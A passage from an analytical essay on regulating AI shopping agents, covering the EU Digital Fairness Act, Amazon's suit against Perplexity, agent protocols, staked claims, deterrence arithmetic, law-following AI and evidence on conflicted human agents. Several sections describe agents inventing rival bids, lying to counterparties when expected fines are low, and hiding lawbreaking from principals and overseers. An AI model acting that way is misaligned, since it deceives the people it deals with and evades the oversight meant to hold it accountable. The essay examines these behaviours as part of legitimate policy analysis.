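Consumers could change the setting at any time and would keep their consumer rights even under the last one. Dolejš adds in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the definition of an automated system isn't tied to the EU's definition of AI, so it may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

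A separate clause requires the agent to disclose if its provider is paid for proposing a contract or has any other conflict of interest involving the merchant. The agent must then ask the consumer to confirm, whatever setting the consumer has chosen. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy without asking, while one funded by sellers' commissions would have to ask each time. That would be awkward for Meta, which hopes to fund Muse with fees on the purchases Muse completes.

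Under the clause, Riedl and Desai's shopper, whose agent overpaid by $25 because of a deal with the seller, would learn about that deal before buying. But the agent could apparently still leave out the cheaper offer, and a shopper who sees the same notice on every purchase may stop reading it. It is also unclear how the clause would work for a shop's own assistant, which has an obvious interest in selling the shop's goods.

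Article 26 mainly protects the principal. It might help a counterparty by accident, for instance if a private seller had to approve a sale before his agent sent someone to his house. Honest shops would also benefit if paying for an agent's recommendation became less effective. But neither the confirmation rules nor the conflict rule would stop a consumer's agent from lying to the furniture restorer.

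The proposal may do more about manipulated agents. Article 10, as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or to "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. A page that tricks an agent arguably distorts what the consumer buys, even if the consumer never sees the page. But Article 10 refers only to consumers, so courts would have to decide whether it covers pages that manipulate agents. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) also leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well where AI agents are involved.

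Article 13 would affect how buyers and sellers divide the surplus only in extreme cases. It would ban prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Vulnerability means something like a disability or a grave misfortune that impairs a person's judgment. Being able to afford only a weak agent would be very unlikely to qualify. A dealer could still use an ordinary adult's browsing history to guess that she would pay $15,000, and ask for $14,900.

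The Commission could fine firms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain cross-border infringements. But the European Parliament and the member states' governments haven't yet agreed to these rules, which would apply only 12 months after entering into force. *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert reactions (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), cites a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

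In that collection, Busch calls the proposal the biggest reform of European consumer law in 20 years and considers the rules on shopping agents especially important. Dolejš reports that the Commission's impact assessment draws on Busch's work, so he isn't a detached judge, but his argument for acting early is still reasonable. The EU regulated online platforms only after a few had become dominant, which made intervention difficult and costly, and trade through agents hasn't reached that point.

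### Who may bring an agent

Platforms can set their own rules for AI agents without waiting for legislators. *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (Rinehart, 2026) describes several approaches. eBay has changed its user agreement to ban "buy-for-me agents". Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, requires such agents to have a human review the order. Amazon has repeatedly updated its robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that automated visitors should avoid but can't block them.

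Some of these rules protect people who sell on a platform. Rinehart points out that a human shopper is slow, whereas thousands of copies of an agent can run at once. A private seller on eBay could suffer if agents won auctions by mistake or tied up goods their principals didn't want, as Muse did with luxury items on The RealReal.

The same rules can also protect the platform's position. An agent that compares eBay with ten other sites gives its user less reason to visit eBay or look at its advertisements. To tell these motives apart, it helps to ask whether a narrower rule would protect sellers just as well and whether the platform's own agents have to follow the rule.

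eBay's ban does poorly on the first of these. It also keeps out an agent that would have paid a seller's full asking price, and a limit on unpaid orders would prevent most of the harm at less cost to sellers. Shopify's review step is narrower and protects both sides from orders that nobody meant to place. But Shopify also directs developers to build its checkout technology into their agents, which serves Shopify whether or not it makes anyone's purchase safer.

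A platform's motives can also raise questions under competition law. Rinehart mentions that the European Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into Meta over changes to WhatsApp's terms that restrict other companies' chatbots. Such a case can protect the excluded companies and their users, but it doesn't require the agents allowed on the platform to treat anyone fairly.

### Amazon and Perplexity

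Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity is the main test so far of whether an American platform can keep outside agents away. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products wouldn't be welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that Amazon also alleged that the assistant violated its terms of service.

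In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to temporarily stop using its Comet browser to enter Amazon customers' accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet had done so "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this view, customers can't let someone else's software into their own accounts if Amazon objects.

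The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold the following week, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On August 4 it threw the order out. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon with the help of Perplexity's tool, so Perplexity probably doesn't "access" Amazon's computers in the legal sense. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law.

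Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court's latest ruling, on September 10, 2026, left the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision doesn't give agents a general right to enter websites. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and did not decide liability in other legal contexts. The decision concerned a temporary order under computer-access laws, so a platform might still succeed with a claim for breach of contract.

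Both companies have their own interests in the case. Amazon has a legitimate reason to want agents labelled, because a marketplace that can't tell agents from people can't limit how many items agents hold or exclude those that have cheated before. But Amazon also wanted to keep Comet out entirely. Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* that Perplexity argued Amazon was trying to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Perplexity gains from an unlabelled agent that no shop can block, but it isn't obvious that anyone else does.

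Rinehart summarises a compromise proposed by the economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas. Users would have the right to send an agent to a platform if it works through their own browser and login, acts only at their direction, identifies itself as an agent for a specific user, and collects no more data than the purchase requires. Comet's assistant would apparently fail the third condition because it did not identify itself as an agent. Rinehart objects that forcing platforms to accept agents would override private contracts before there are settled standards or a good understanding of the risks.

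The August ruling also leaves merchants unsure whom to hold responsible. The Software & Information Industry Association, which backed Amazon's request for a rehearing, complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what it does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). If the law treats an agent's visit to a shop as its user's visit, a merchant may have trouble holding the provider responsible for what happens there, and the user may not know what the agent did. Britain's CMA holds businesses responsible for the agents they use to deal with customers, but its guidance doesn't cover a customer's agent that wrongs a business.

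Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate on July 21, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would require large platforms to admit agents from providers registered with the FTC, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms and with access equivalent to what users have. Agents would connect through a separate channel instead of controlling a customer's browser as Comet does. Platforms could revoke an agent's access for good reason but would have to report refusals to the FTC.

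This would make it harder for platforms to use safety as a pretext and would let them exclude agents that misbehave. Registered agents would also have to keep auditable records, which might help a merchant prove that an agent had lied. The agent owes most of the bill's other duties to its user.

The bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user or who bears the loss from a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a booking that costs much more than they expected. If the user can cancel, the hotel may be left with an empty room through no fault of its own.

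### Identifying and authorising agents

Technical standards could answer some of these questions before the law does. A *protocol* is a set of rules for the messages that computer systems exchange. Google developed its Universal Commerce Protocol with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and made it compatible with several other protocols, including the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets a buyer sign an electronic mandate for, say, a television under $800. Another signed record covers the exact item and price.

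A shop can use such records to show that the buyer authorised the purchase, and the buyer can use them to show that an agent exceeded its limit. The records don't show that the price was fair or that either side told the truth. A mandate with an $800 limit could even hurt the buyer if the shop saw the limit before naming its price, because the limit may be close to the most the buyer would pay.

CERRE recommends "compliance by protocol", under which protocol messages would carry the information, consent and means of redress that the law requires. For example, a sale might not go through until the shop's system had sent the full price and cancellation terms, and the buyer's agent had disclosed any commission. CERRE expects this to make compliance largely self-enforcing.

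That is plausible for information that is either present or missing. A program can check that a shop has filled in the field for battery life, but it can't tell from the message whether the figure is true. Most protocols also come from companies that sell agents or run shops, and whoever decides which agents count as trustworthy can use that power against rivals. Rinehart therefore wants policymakers to leave room for competing protocols and not to endorse one.

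### Making sellers back their claims

A marketplace can make lying expensive without checking every message. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) studies fraudulent sellers who use generative AI agents and advertise better products than they deliver. Customer reviews are the usual defence, but dishonest sellers corrupt them with bots and fake accounts.

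The proposed remedy is the *staked claim*, in which a seller puts up money behind a statement. Suppose a seller says that a pair of headphones runs for 30 hours and stakes $50 on it. If a buyer complains and a test shows 12 hours, the seller loses the $50. Honest sellers get their money back, so a stake costs them little, while a liar can expect to lose it whenever someone checks. Opening a new account under another name doesn't help the liar, because the new account needs a stake too.

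The experiment had 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. Mehta and colleagues observed deception by agents and found that staked claims limited it without sellers having to become more scrupulous. This result is direct evidence that a market rule can protect buyers from dishonest sellers, which studies of collusion between firms don't provide.

The method suits claims that someone can check later, such as battery life, but not a seller's claim about the lowest price she would accept. Putting up a stake is also harder for a small trader with little spare cash than for a large one. And the marketplace needs a reliable way to settle disputes, or buyers will challenge true claims in the hope of a payout.

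### What sellers want

Kommersant's *Продавцы маркетплейсов предложили разработать правила торговли через ИИ-агентов* (2026) reported on December 3 that a Russian association of online traders had written to the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, to propose rules for trade through AI agents. The association fears that agents which search for and choose goods will put new barriers between businesses and buyers. It wants sellers to have equal access to buyers, and agents to disclose any commercial interest behind their recommendations. It also wants the government to specify how agents conclude contracts, how far their authority extends and who is liable when something goes wrong. The government's office said it would consider the letter in the usual way.

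The sellers' request for disclosure closely resembles the EU's proposed rule on conflicts of interest, which is meant to protect buyers. The hidden deal that costs a shopper $25 also loses the cheaper shop a sale, so honest sellers and buyers both want disclosure. They may disagree about equal access, because a loyal agent that sends every customer to the cheapest shop treats sellers very unequally. A rule that made the agent spread purchases among shops would make the people it works for pay more.

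## The argument for loyal agents under good institutions

An agent that sends every customer to the cheapest honest shop does those customers a service, and the dearer shops lose nothing that they were entitled to. Much of the writing on AI agents aims at something like this: agents that work wholly for their principals, in markets whose rules look after everyone else. No single author makes the whole case for this arrangement. Assembled from several of them, it runs as follows:

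1. Rules that bind every agent protect counterparties better than the good will of any one agent.
2. Lawmakers and marketplaces can make such rules good enough.
3. An agent with divided loyalties costs its principal money, and the principal can't see how much.
4. Whoever decides how much an agent cares about other people gains a discretion that they can abuse.
5. So agents should be loyal, and fairness to counterparties should come from the rules.

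Most of the support for relying on rules comes from economists who design auctions and mediators. Researchers at Stanford University and Consumer Reports argue that divided loyalty harms the people agents work for. The worry about discretion goes back at least to Friedman, who compared a charitable executive to someone imposing a tax without a vote. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry about AI developers. None of these writers defends the full conclusion. The Stanford and Consumer Reports researchers focus on agents that secretly serve companies and hardly mention fairness to the other side, and O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties alone will make loyal agents follow the rules.

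The argument is strongest when both sides have a capable agent. Suppose a marketplace confirms that rival bids are real and makes sellers disclose crashes, and the buyer and seller of the used car each have a loyal agent. Neither agent has to work out a fair price or guess how much the other side needs the money. If the seller's agent exaggerates the car's condition, the buyer's agent has a strong reason to check. A fair-minded agent would add little to this, and whatever it did add would leave its principal with a worse deal.

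### Good will that misses the cheats

Suppose 20 of every 100 car sellers would let an agent invent a rival bidder. If sellers can choose between honest agents and agents that lie, the other 80 may choose honest ones, but these 20 will choose agents that lie. Honest agents then mainly protect buyers from sellers who wouldn't have cheated them anyway. A marketplace that checks every bid also protects buyers from the 20 sellers who would.

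This is a good argument against relying on fairness as an optional feature, but a weaker one against limits that every major provider trains into its models. If three companies supplied nearly all the agents and none of those agents would invent a bidder, the 20 sellers would have few alternatives. Riedl and Desai point out that a malicious user can look for a model without safety training, but running one often takes suitable hardware and technical skill. A large dealership could manage that more easily than someone selling one car.

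A limit that all the main providers share works much like a rule, except that no legislature approved it and any provider can drop it. So the comparison isn't always between a rule for everyone and one agent's conscience. A shared limit can also cover things that no marketplace can check, such as whether the buyer of the misread car had recognised the rare version.

### When a lie pays

Rules against lying protect buyers only if sellers' agents have reason to obey them. Suppose inventing a rival bidder gains the seller $900, and the marketplace catches 5% of lies and fines each one it proves $10,000. The expected fine is 0.05 × $10,000 = $500, so the lie earns $400 on average. The lie loses money on average only if the detection rate is above 9%. If the seller also has to return the $900 when caught, that threshold falls to 900/10,900, or about 8.3%.

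Even a one-in-twenty chance of a $10,000 fine would frighten many people, but a loyal agent that handles a thousand sales for a dealer has no reason to fear it. If the agent lies in every sale, it can expect to gain $900,000 and pay about 50 fines totalling $500,000.

The marketplace could raise the fine above $18,000, which would deter the lie even if the chance of detection were only 5%. But a private seller who has only $3,000 can't pay $18,000, or even $10,000. The most she can lose is $3,000, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 30% to deter her agent.

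False accusations make lying even harder to deter. If *p* is the chance of a fine after a lie, *q* the chance of a fine after an honest sale, *F* the fine and *G* the gain from lying, deterrence requires (*p* − *q*) × *F* to be at least *G*. With *q* at 1%, the marketplace has to catch 10% of lies instead of 9%, and honest sellers lose an average of $100 per sale to mistaken fines. Raising *F* deters more lies but also increases honest sellers' losses.

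Software could raise or lower the detection rate. A marketplace that holds all the bids can automatically check every claim about a rival bid and catch nearly all the false ones. But *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that companies facing liability may discard logs or split a system across jurisdictions to make responsibility hard to trace. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an agent with an erasable memory leaves less evidence, and that it might hide its lawbreaking even from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. For lies that can't be checked, such as an agent's claim that its client is flying out tonight and must have an answer within the hour, the detection rate may never get near 9%.

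Whether rules can be good enough therefore depends on the kind of lie. They probably can be for fake bids. To stop invented deadlines and hard-luck stories, a marketplace would need either very intrusive monitoring or fines that few private sellers could pay.

### Whether fines spoil good conduct

Fines may also damage the honesty people already have. The economist Samuel Bowles collects the evidence in *The Moral Economy* (2016). In the best-known case, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have started seeing lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

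Bowles also discusses an experiment in rural Colombia in which villagers decided how much to take from a shared forest. When the experimenters introduced a small, rarely enforced fine, the villagers at first took less, but their choices then drifted towards plain self-interest. Groups that could talk to each other instead did better. Bowles accepts that incentives sometimes work. When Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic bags in 2002, their use fell by more than 90% within weeks. He suggests that people took the tax as a message about litter because a public campaign had explained its purpose.

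This may not apply to software. Announcing a fine doesn't change a finished model's training. But the model may read about the fine in its instructions, and it has learned from text written by people who often treat fines as prices. An agent that would have refused to invent a bidder might weigh the gain from lying against the expected fine once it learns that the lie carries a $10,000 fine and a 5% chance of detection. Researchers could test this by giving an honest agent the same negotiations with and without notice of a fine too small to deter lying. The simulated market in which fines reduced collusion can't answer the question, because nobody had trained its models against collusion, so there was no good conduct for the fines to crowd out.

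Training is a more serious route. A provider that trained its agent to maximise profit after fines would teach it to lie whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected fine. Anthropic has seen training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents contribute to dishonesty in one of its models.

Bowles's evidence applies most directly to the people around the agent. A provider that pays for honesty training might cut it once marketplaces start fining lies, reasoning that the marketplace now deals with the problem. A seller who would have been ashamed to cheat a buyer might decide that cheating is acceptable as long as they pay the occasional fine. A marketplace can reduce this risk by banning agents that lie instead of fining them, since people are less likely to mistake a ban for the price of lying.

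### Agents that don't do the sum

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building agents that never make this calculation. Their *law-following* agent is a rule-bound agent whose limits come from the law. They contrast it with the "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it isn't worthwhile. A henchman can still be cautious, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because the risk of a traffic stop outweighs the few minutes saved. Facing the $10,000 fine, a henchman lies if the detection rate is 5% and is honest if it is 10%, while a law-following agent is honest at both rates.

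The distinction is old in legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. suggested looking at the law from the perspective of a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him. The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart described an "internal point of view", from which people use legal rules to guide and judge conduct, not merely to predict punishment. Whether software can hold any point of view is disputed, but O'Keefe and colleagues' argument requires only that developers can design an agent to behave as if it had one. Developers choose what kind of agents to build, a control nobody has over how many people are bad men.

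They also argue that the law already treats other artificial actors this way. Legislatures don't rely only on fining corporations after a violation. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve companies that repeatedly break the law, and directors who deliberately cause a company to break it violate their own duties.

Like the deterrence sum, this case assumes that punishment is unreliable. O'Keefe and colleagues give three reasons: lawbreaking by agents may be difficult or expensive to detect, victims may struggle to prove what caused their loss, and some companies arrange their affairs so that they can't pay damages. They also expect a market for henchmen, because every legal limit makes it harder for principals to get what they want. They would therefore support liability for those who build or use henchmen and, where the stakes are high enough, a requirement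 to show that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it.

Because law-following agents would be honest even without a marketplace's rules, they would make those rules easier to enforce against other agents. Suppose a marketplace hosts 10,000 sales a month and can investigate 500 of them, and an investigation always finds a lie if there is one. If every agent is a henchman, each faces a 5% chance of detection, and lying is profitable. Now suppose that independent testers have certified the seller's agent as law-following in 6,000 of the sales. The marketplace can use nearly all its investigations on the other 4,000, where the chance of detection rises to about 12% and lying is no longer profitable.

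One technical objection, which O'Keefe and colleagues raise themselves, is that current training methods often fail, so a developer that tries to build a law-following agent may not succeed. Legal doctrine also has to adapt. A crime such as fraud usually requires a state of mind, and courts would have to decide how that applies to a program. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that in many cases courts could ignore the question. An agent complies with a law against using false or misleading statements to obtain someone's property as long as it never does so, whatever happens inside it, and complying would rule out the invented bidder.

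Under the law-following AI proposal, the law would impose duties on agents without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, compares this with Spanish law's treatment of entities without legal personality. The proposal is still at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) record discussions among more than forty scholars but do not state a consensus.

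O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is stronger in government, their main concern, than in commerce, because an official's refusal to carry out an illegal order has been an important check on power. They say they are unsure when other uses would justify a legal requirement. They leave open which laws an agent should follow and how strictly, although they consider basic tort law, which includes fraud, more important than niche regulations.

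A law-following agent would still leave the counterparty unprotected where the law is lenient. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, for example, don't ordinarily treat a claim about what settlement a client would accept as a statement of material fact. An agent that followed such rules could say that the car seller's minimum was $14,000 when it was $12,000, which Anthropic's stricter honesty rule would forbid.

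### What the loyalty proposals ask for

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, make the most detailed recent case against divided loyalty. They want Congress to treat companies that develop or deploy consumer agents as *fiduciaries*, people whom the law requires to put someone else's interests ahead of their own. The duty would fall on the companies and not on their software. It would cover only the task that the user has delegated, and it would start with fields such as finance and healthcare. It has at least four parts:

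- Companies disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- They don't let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user.
- They use data from the agent's work only for the user's task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- They get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions.

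The brief says that disclosure alone isn't enough, because it works only when customers have the time and skill to evaluate what they read, and an alternative if they dislike it. A traveller whose agent books an affiliated hotel may never see the cheaper, better-reviewed one. Private lawsuits won't be enough either, because users can't see most breaches and usually lose little from each one. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want regulators involved, with a requirement to report incidents such as unauthorised actions and financial damage.

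Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, a joint project with Consumer Reports, similarly aims to have agents act in the consumer's best interests rather than those of vendors or platforms. It plans a neutral service that would rate the agents, but what the ratings should measure is still undecided. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop where participants disagreed about whether a loyal agent need only avoid harm or must actively advance the consumer's interests, and whether to have three grades of loyalty or just pass and fail.

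These proposals are meant to prevent conflicts of interest, not to make agents ignore the other side, and parts of them would help counterparties. Genasci Smith and colleagues want shops and banks to be able to verify whom an agent represents, which company controls it and what it is authorized to do. The Loyal Agents project also promotes a duty of care, defined as an obligation to avoid foreseeable harm "to others". Read literally, that includes the other party to a deal. But neither proposal specifies what an agent owes a seller who is about to accept far too little.

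### What divided loyalty cost home sellers

Estate agents are the best-measured human example. Levitt and Syverson (2005), in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed*, compared homes that American estate agents sold for clients with the agents' own homes. After allowing for differences between the houses, the agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer.

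The usual commission explains why. NBER's *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* (2005), a summary of the study, gives the example of a $300,000 house, where an extra 3.7% is $11,100. After a 6% commission, the owner would keep $10,434 of that. The owner's agent would get about $167, after sharing the commission with the buyer's agent and both firms. If another week of advertising and viewings costs the agent more than $167, the agent does better by urging the owner to take the lower offer now.

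The pattern fits an information advantage, although agents might also own nicer houses in ways the data don't record. The gap was 4.3% in neighbourhoods with varied houses, where owners have trouble judging what theirs is worth, and 2.3% where the houses were much alike. It also shrank from 4.9% in 1992–95 to 3.2% in 1996–99, as the internet made it easier to look up prices.

*Dual agency*, in which one agent or firm represents both buyer and seller, creates a sharper conflict. Real Estate News' *Sellers lose over $2K on typical dual agency transaction* (2026) reported a May 2026 estimate by Zillow, a property website, that sellers had lost $1.49 billion to dual agency over three years. According to the Star-Telegram, the loss averages $2,165 per seller, and an agent who finds the buyer for a $403,200 home can earn about $24,000 instead of $12,000. Holding out for another $10,000 would add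 only a few hundred dollars to the commission, so the agent has little reason to risk losing the in-house buyer. However, the average loss is only about half a percent of that home's price, and Zillow has a stake in the issue, since the same analysis warns sellers against keeping their homes off the listing services that feed sites like its own.

Other studies suggest that the effect varies widely around the average. *Dual Agent Distortions in Real Estate Transactions* (Johnson, Lin and Xie, 2015) found no overall effect on price. But dual agency was associated with prices 6.35% higher when the agent owned the home, 5.14% lower when a bank owned it and 25.10% lower when the government did. Government-owned homes may differ from others in ways that are hard to control for, but the figures are what one would expect if sellers who watch their agents least lose the most.

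Buyers can lose too. Han and Hong (2015), in *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*, found that agents promoted their own firm's listings more when it earned them more, and that the effect was weaker when consumers knew more about agents' incentives. The journal version, *Understanding In-House Transactions*, attributes about a third of in-house sales to such promotion and finds that it left buyers significantly worse off.

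This evidence supports the claim that divided loyalty costs principals money in ways they can't easily see, but it doesn't show that loyalty is better for everyone. When an agent talks an owner into selling for $11,100 too little, the buyer saves $11,100 that a fully loyal agent would have got for the owner. Only some of the harm, such as steering buyers to homes that suit them less, is a loss with no matching gain for the other side.

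The housing studies also complicate the case for a new duty. Estate agents ordinarily already owe sellers a fiduciary duty, yet the 3.7% gap appeared. Disclosure may have done more than Genasci Smith and colleagues would expect. In 1984 Hawaii began requiring agents to tell both parties in writing about dual agency. Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Dual Agency*, studied about 2,000 sales before the law and 2,000 after it, and found that the price reduction associated with dual agency fell from 8.0% to 1.4%. The study has no comparison state, so other changes in the same years could explain the drop. A house is also the largest sale of most people's lives, so they may read a notice about it more carefully than one of many notices from a shopping agent.

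Consent often accompanies disclosure but seems to be a weaker protection. Consumer Federation of America's *Double-Dipping by Real Estate Agents* (2021) notes that most states require the seller to agree to dual agency, but few sellers object. The agent explains the choice to them and says that agreeing will mean a quick sale.

### Fiduciary duties in financial advice

Finance gives more direct evidence of what a duty of loyalty can do. In 2015 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that retirement savers whose advisers had conflicts of interest earned about one percentage point less a year. At 5% a year instead of 6%, $100,000 invested for 20 years grows to about $55,000 less. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), by Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi, compares sales of deferred annuities, a retirement product, in states that imposed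 a fiduciary duty on brokers and states that didn't. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point.

The two estimates cover different products, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other. But they suggest that a legal duty helps clients without eliminating the full cost of conflicts of interest.

A duty on AI companies might work better, because software is easier to test than people. An auditor can run an AI agent through the same thousand purchases with and without a referral fee, and see whether its choices change. No one can run this test on an estate agent, who can't sell the same house both with and without a commission.

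An individual user has no such option. The seller's agent that gives the buyer's gain a weight of one half asks $13,000 instead of $13,500, which costs the seller an average of $83 per attempt. But each attempt ends either in a sale or in nothing, so the results vary by hundreds of dollars. An observer who saw only the sellers' gains would need about 450 attempts with each kind of agent to tell a difference that small from chance, so someone selling one car will not notice it.

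### Who sets an agent's sympathies

The half-weight agent also shows why discretion matters. Whoever chose that weight moved money from sellers to buyers in every sale the agent handled, and could change the weight overnight. A provider might give small shops more weight than chains, or favor causes its staff support, as in Riedl and Desai's example of the phonograph seller who pledged to help animals.

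O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the problem with Google's image generator, Gemini. In early 2024, after Google tuned it to show a range of people, it drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Critics took this as evidence that Google's employees were building their politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some such training is legitimate and that products need it to be useful, but they worry about developers overriding lawful requests based on values that nobody else chose.

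They prefer the law as a source of limits because elected legislatures make it, courts can strike it down, and settled procedures exist for resolving disputes about what it means. In ethics, no court has the final say in such disputes. A seller who disagrees with a rule on disclosing crashes can campaign to change it, but she can't vote on how much weight an AI company's agent gives to buyers' interests.

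Legitimate institutions can still make bad laws, though. Companies lobby over consumer law, and legislatures can take years to notice a new kind of harm. Following the law also leaves room for discretion, since an agent has to interpret vague terms such as "misleading", and its provider's training shapes how it interprets them.

The most damaging abuse would be a conflict of interest that looks like fairness. Suppose one company provides agents to both buyers and sellers, and some buyers pay it a monthly subscription. It programs the sellers' agents to give subscribers' gains a weight of one half and other buyers' gains no weight. Subscribers then pay $500 less for a car at sellers' expense, which makes the subscription attractive. If a seller complained, the company could defend the weighting as consideration for buyers.

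### Which agents the argument reaches

The argument clearly applies to conflicted agents, which cost their principals money without their knowledge and give the provider a power it has a strong incentive to abuse. The same two objections apply to a fair-minded agent if its provider doesn't disclose the agent's generosity, even if the provider doesn't profit from it.

Neither objection has much force against an agent that is openly fair-minded. Suppose a car seller who dislikes haggling chooses an agent after reading that it will stop at its best estimate of the midpoint between the two reservation prices. She knows what she is giving up and has decided for herself how much to care about the buyer. A defender of loyalty has to accept this, because an agent that refused to be generous when its principal asked it to be would be disloyal.

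Rule-bound agents fare better still. A law-following agent's limits come from public rules, so the developer has little say in them, and its principal loses only what breaking the law would have gained. A provider that forbids all lying, including lawful bluffs, does use some discretion, but an honesty rule is short, easy to publish, and the same for a pensioner as for a dealership, so it is hard to turn into a favour for a paying partner. The argument also depends on agents of this kind. At a detection rate of 5%, rules backed by a $10,000 fine don't protect buyers from purely loyal agents, but they work if most agents are honest regardless of the fine.

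The best reply on behalf of strict loyalty is that any concern for the counterparty makes conflicts of interest harder to police. When an agent must get the best lawful deal for its principal, an auditor can check whether it passed up a better offer. Once the agent may also consider what is fair to the other side, it can defend any bad deal as an attempt to be fair. The agent that sent a car to a dealer for $13,000 because the dealer was paying it, when a private buyer would have paid $14,000, could claim that it was being fair to the dealer. American law is strict about human agents' side benefits for a similar reason. The record of dual agency suggests that asking principals for consent wouldn't help much, because most people agree to whatever their agent puts in front of them.

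This is a strong reply to a provider that wants its agent to "consider all parties", but it's less persuasive against a fixed, published policy. An auditor can check whether an agent gave every buyer's gain a weight of one half as easily as whether it gave them all no weight, and the company that favoured its subscribers would fail both tests. Nor is it an argument against honesty, because getting the best lawful deal doesn't involve lying to the buyer.

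Cases are harder when the agent is honest and lawful but existing rules don't protect the other party. For example, an agent might return a lamp to a small shop because it has found the same one cheaper elsewhere. A believer in loyal agents would say that lawmakers should change the rule on returns, perhaps by letting shops charge for returns an agent makes only to save money. Until they do, the shop bears the cost of each return, unless the customer has asked for an agent that considers the shop's costs.
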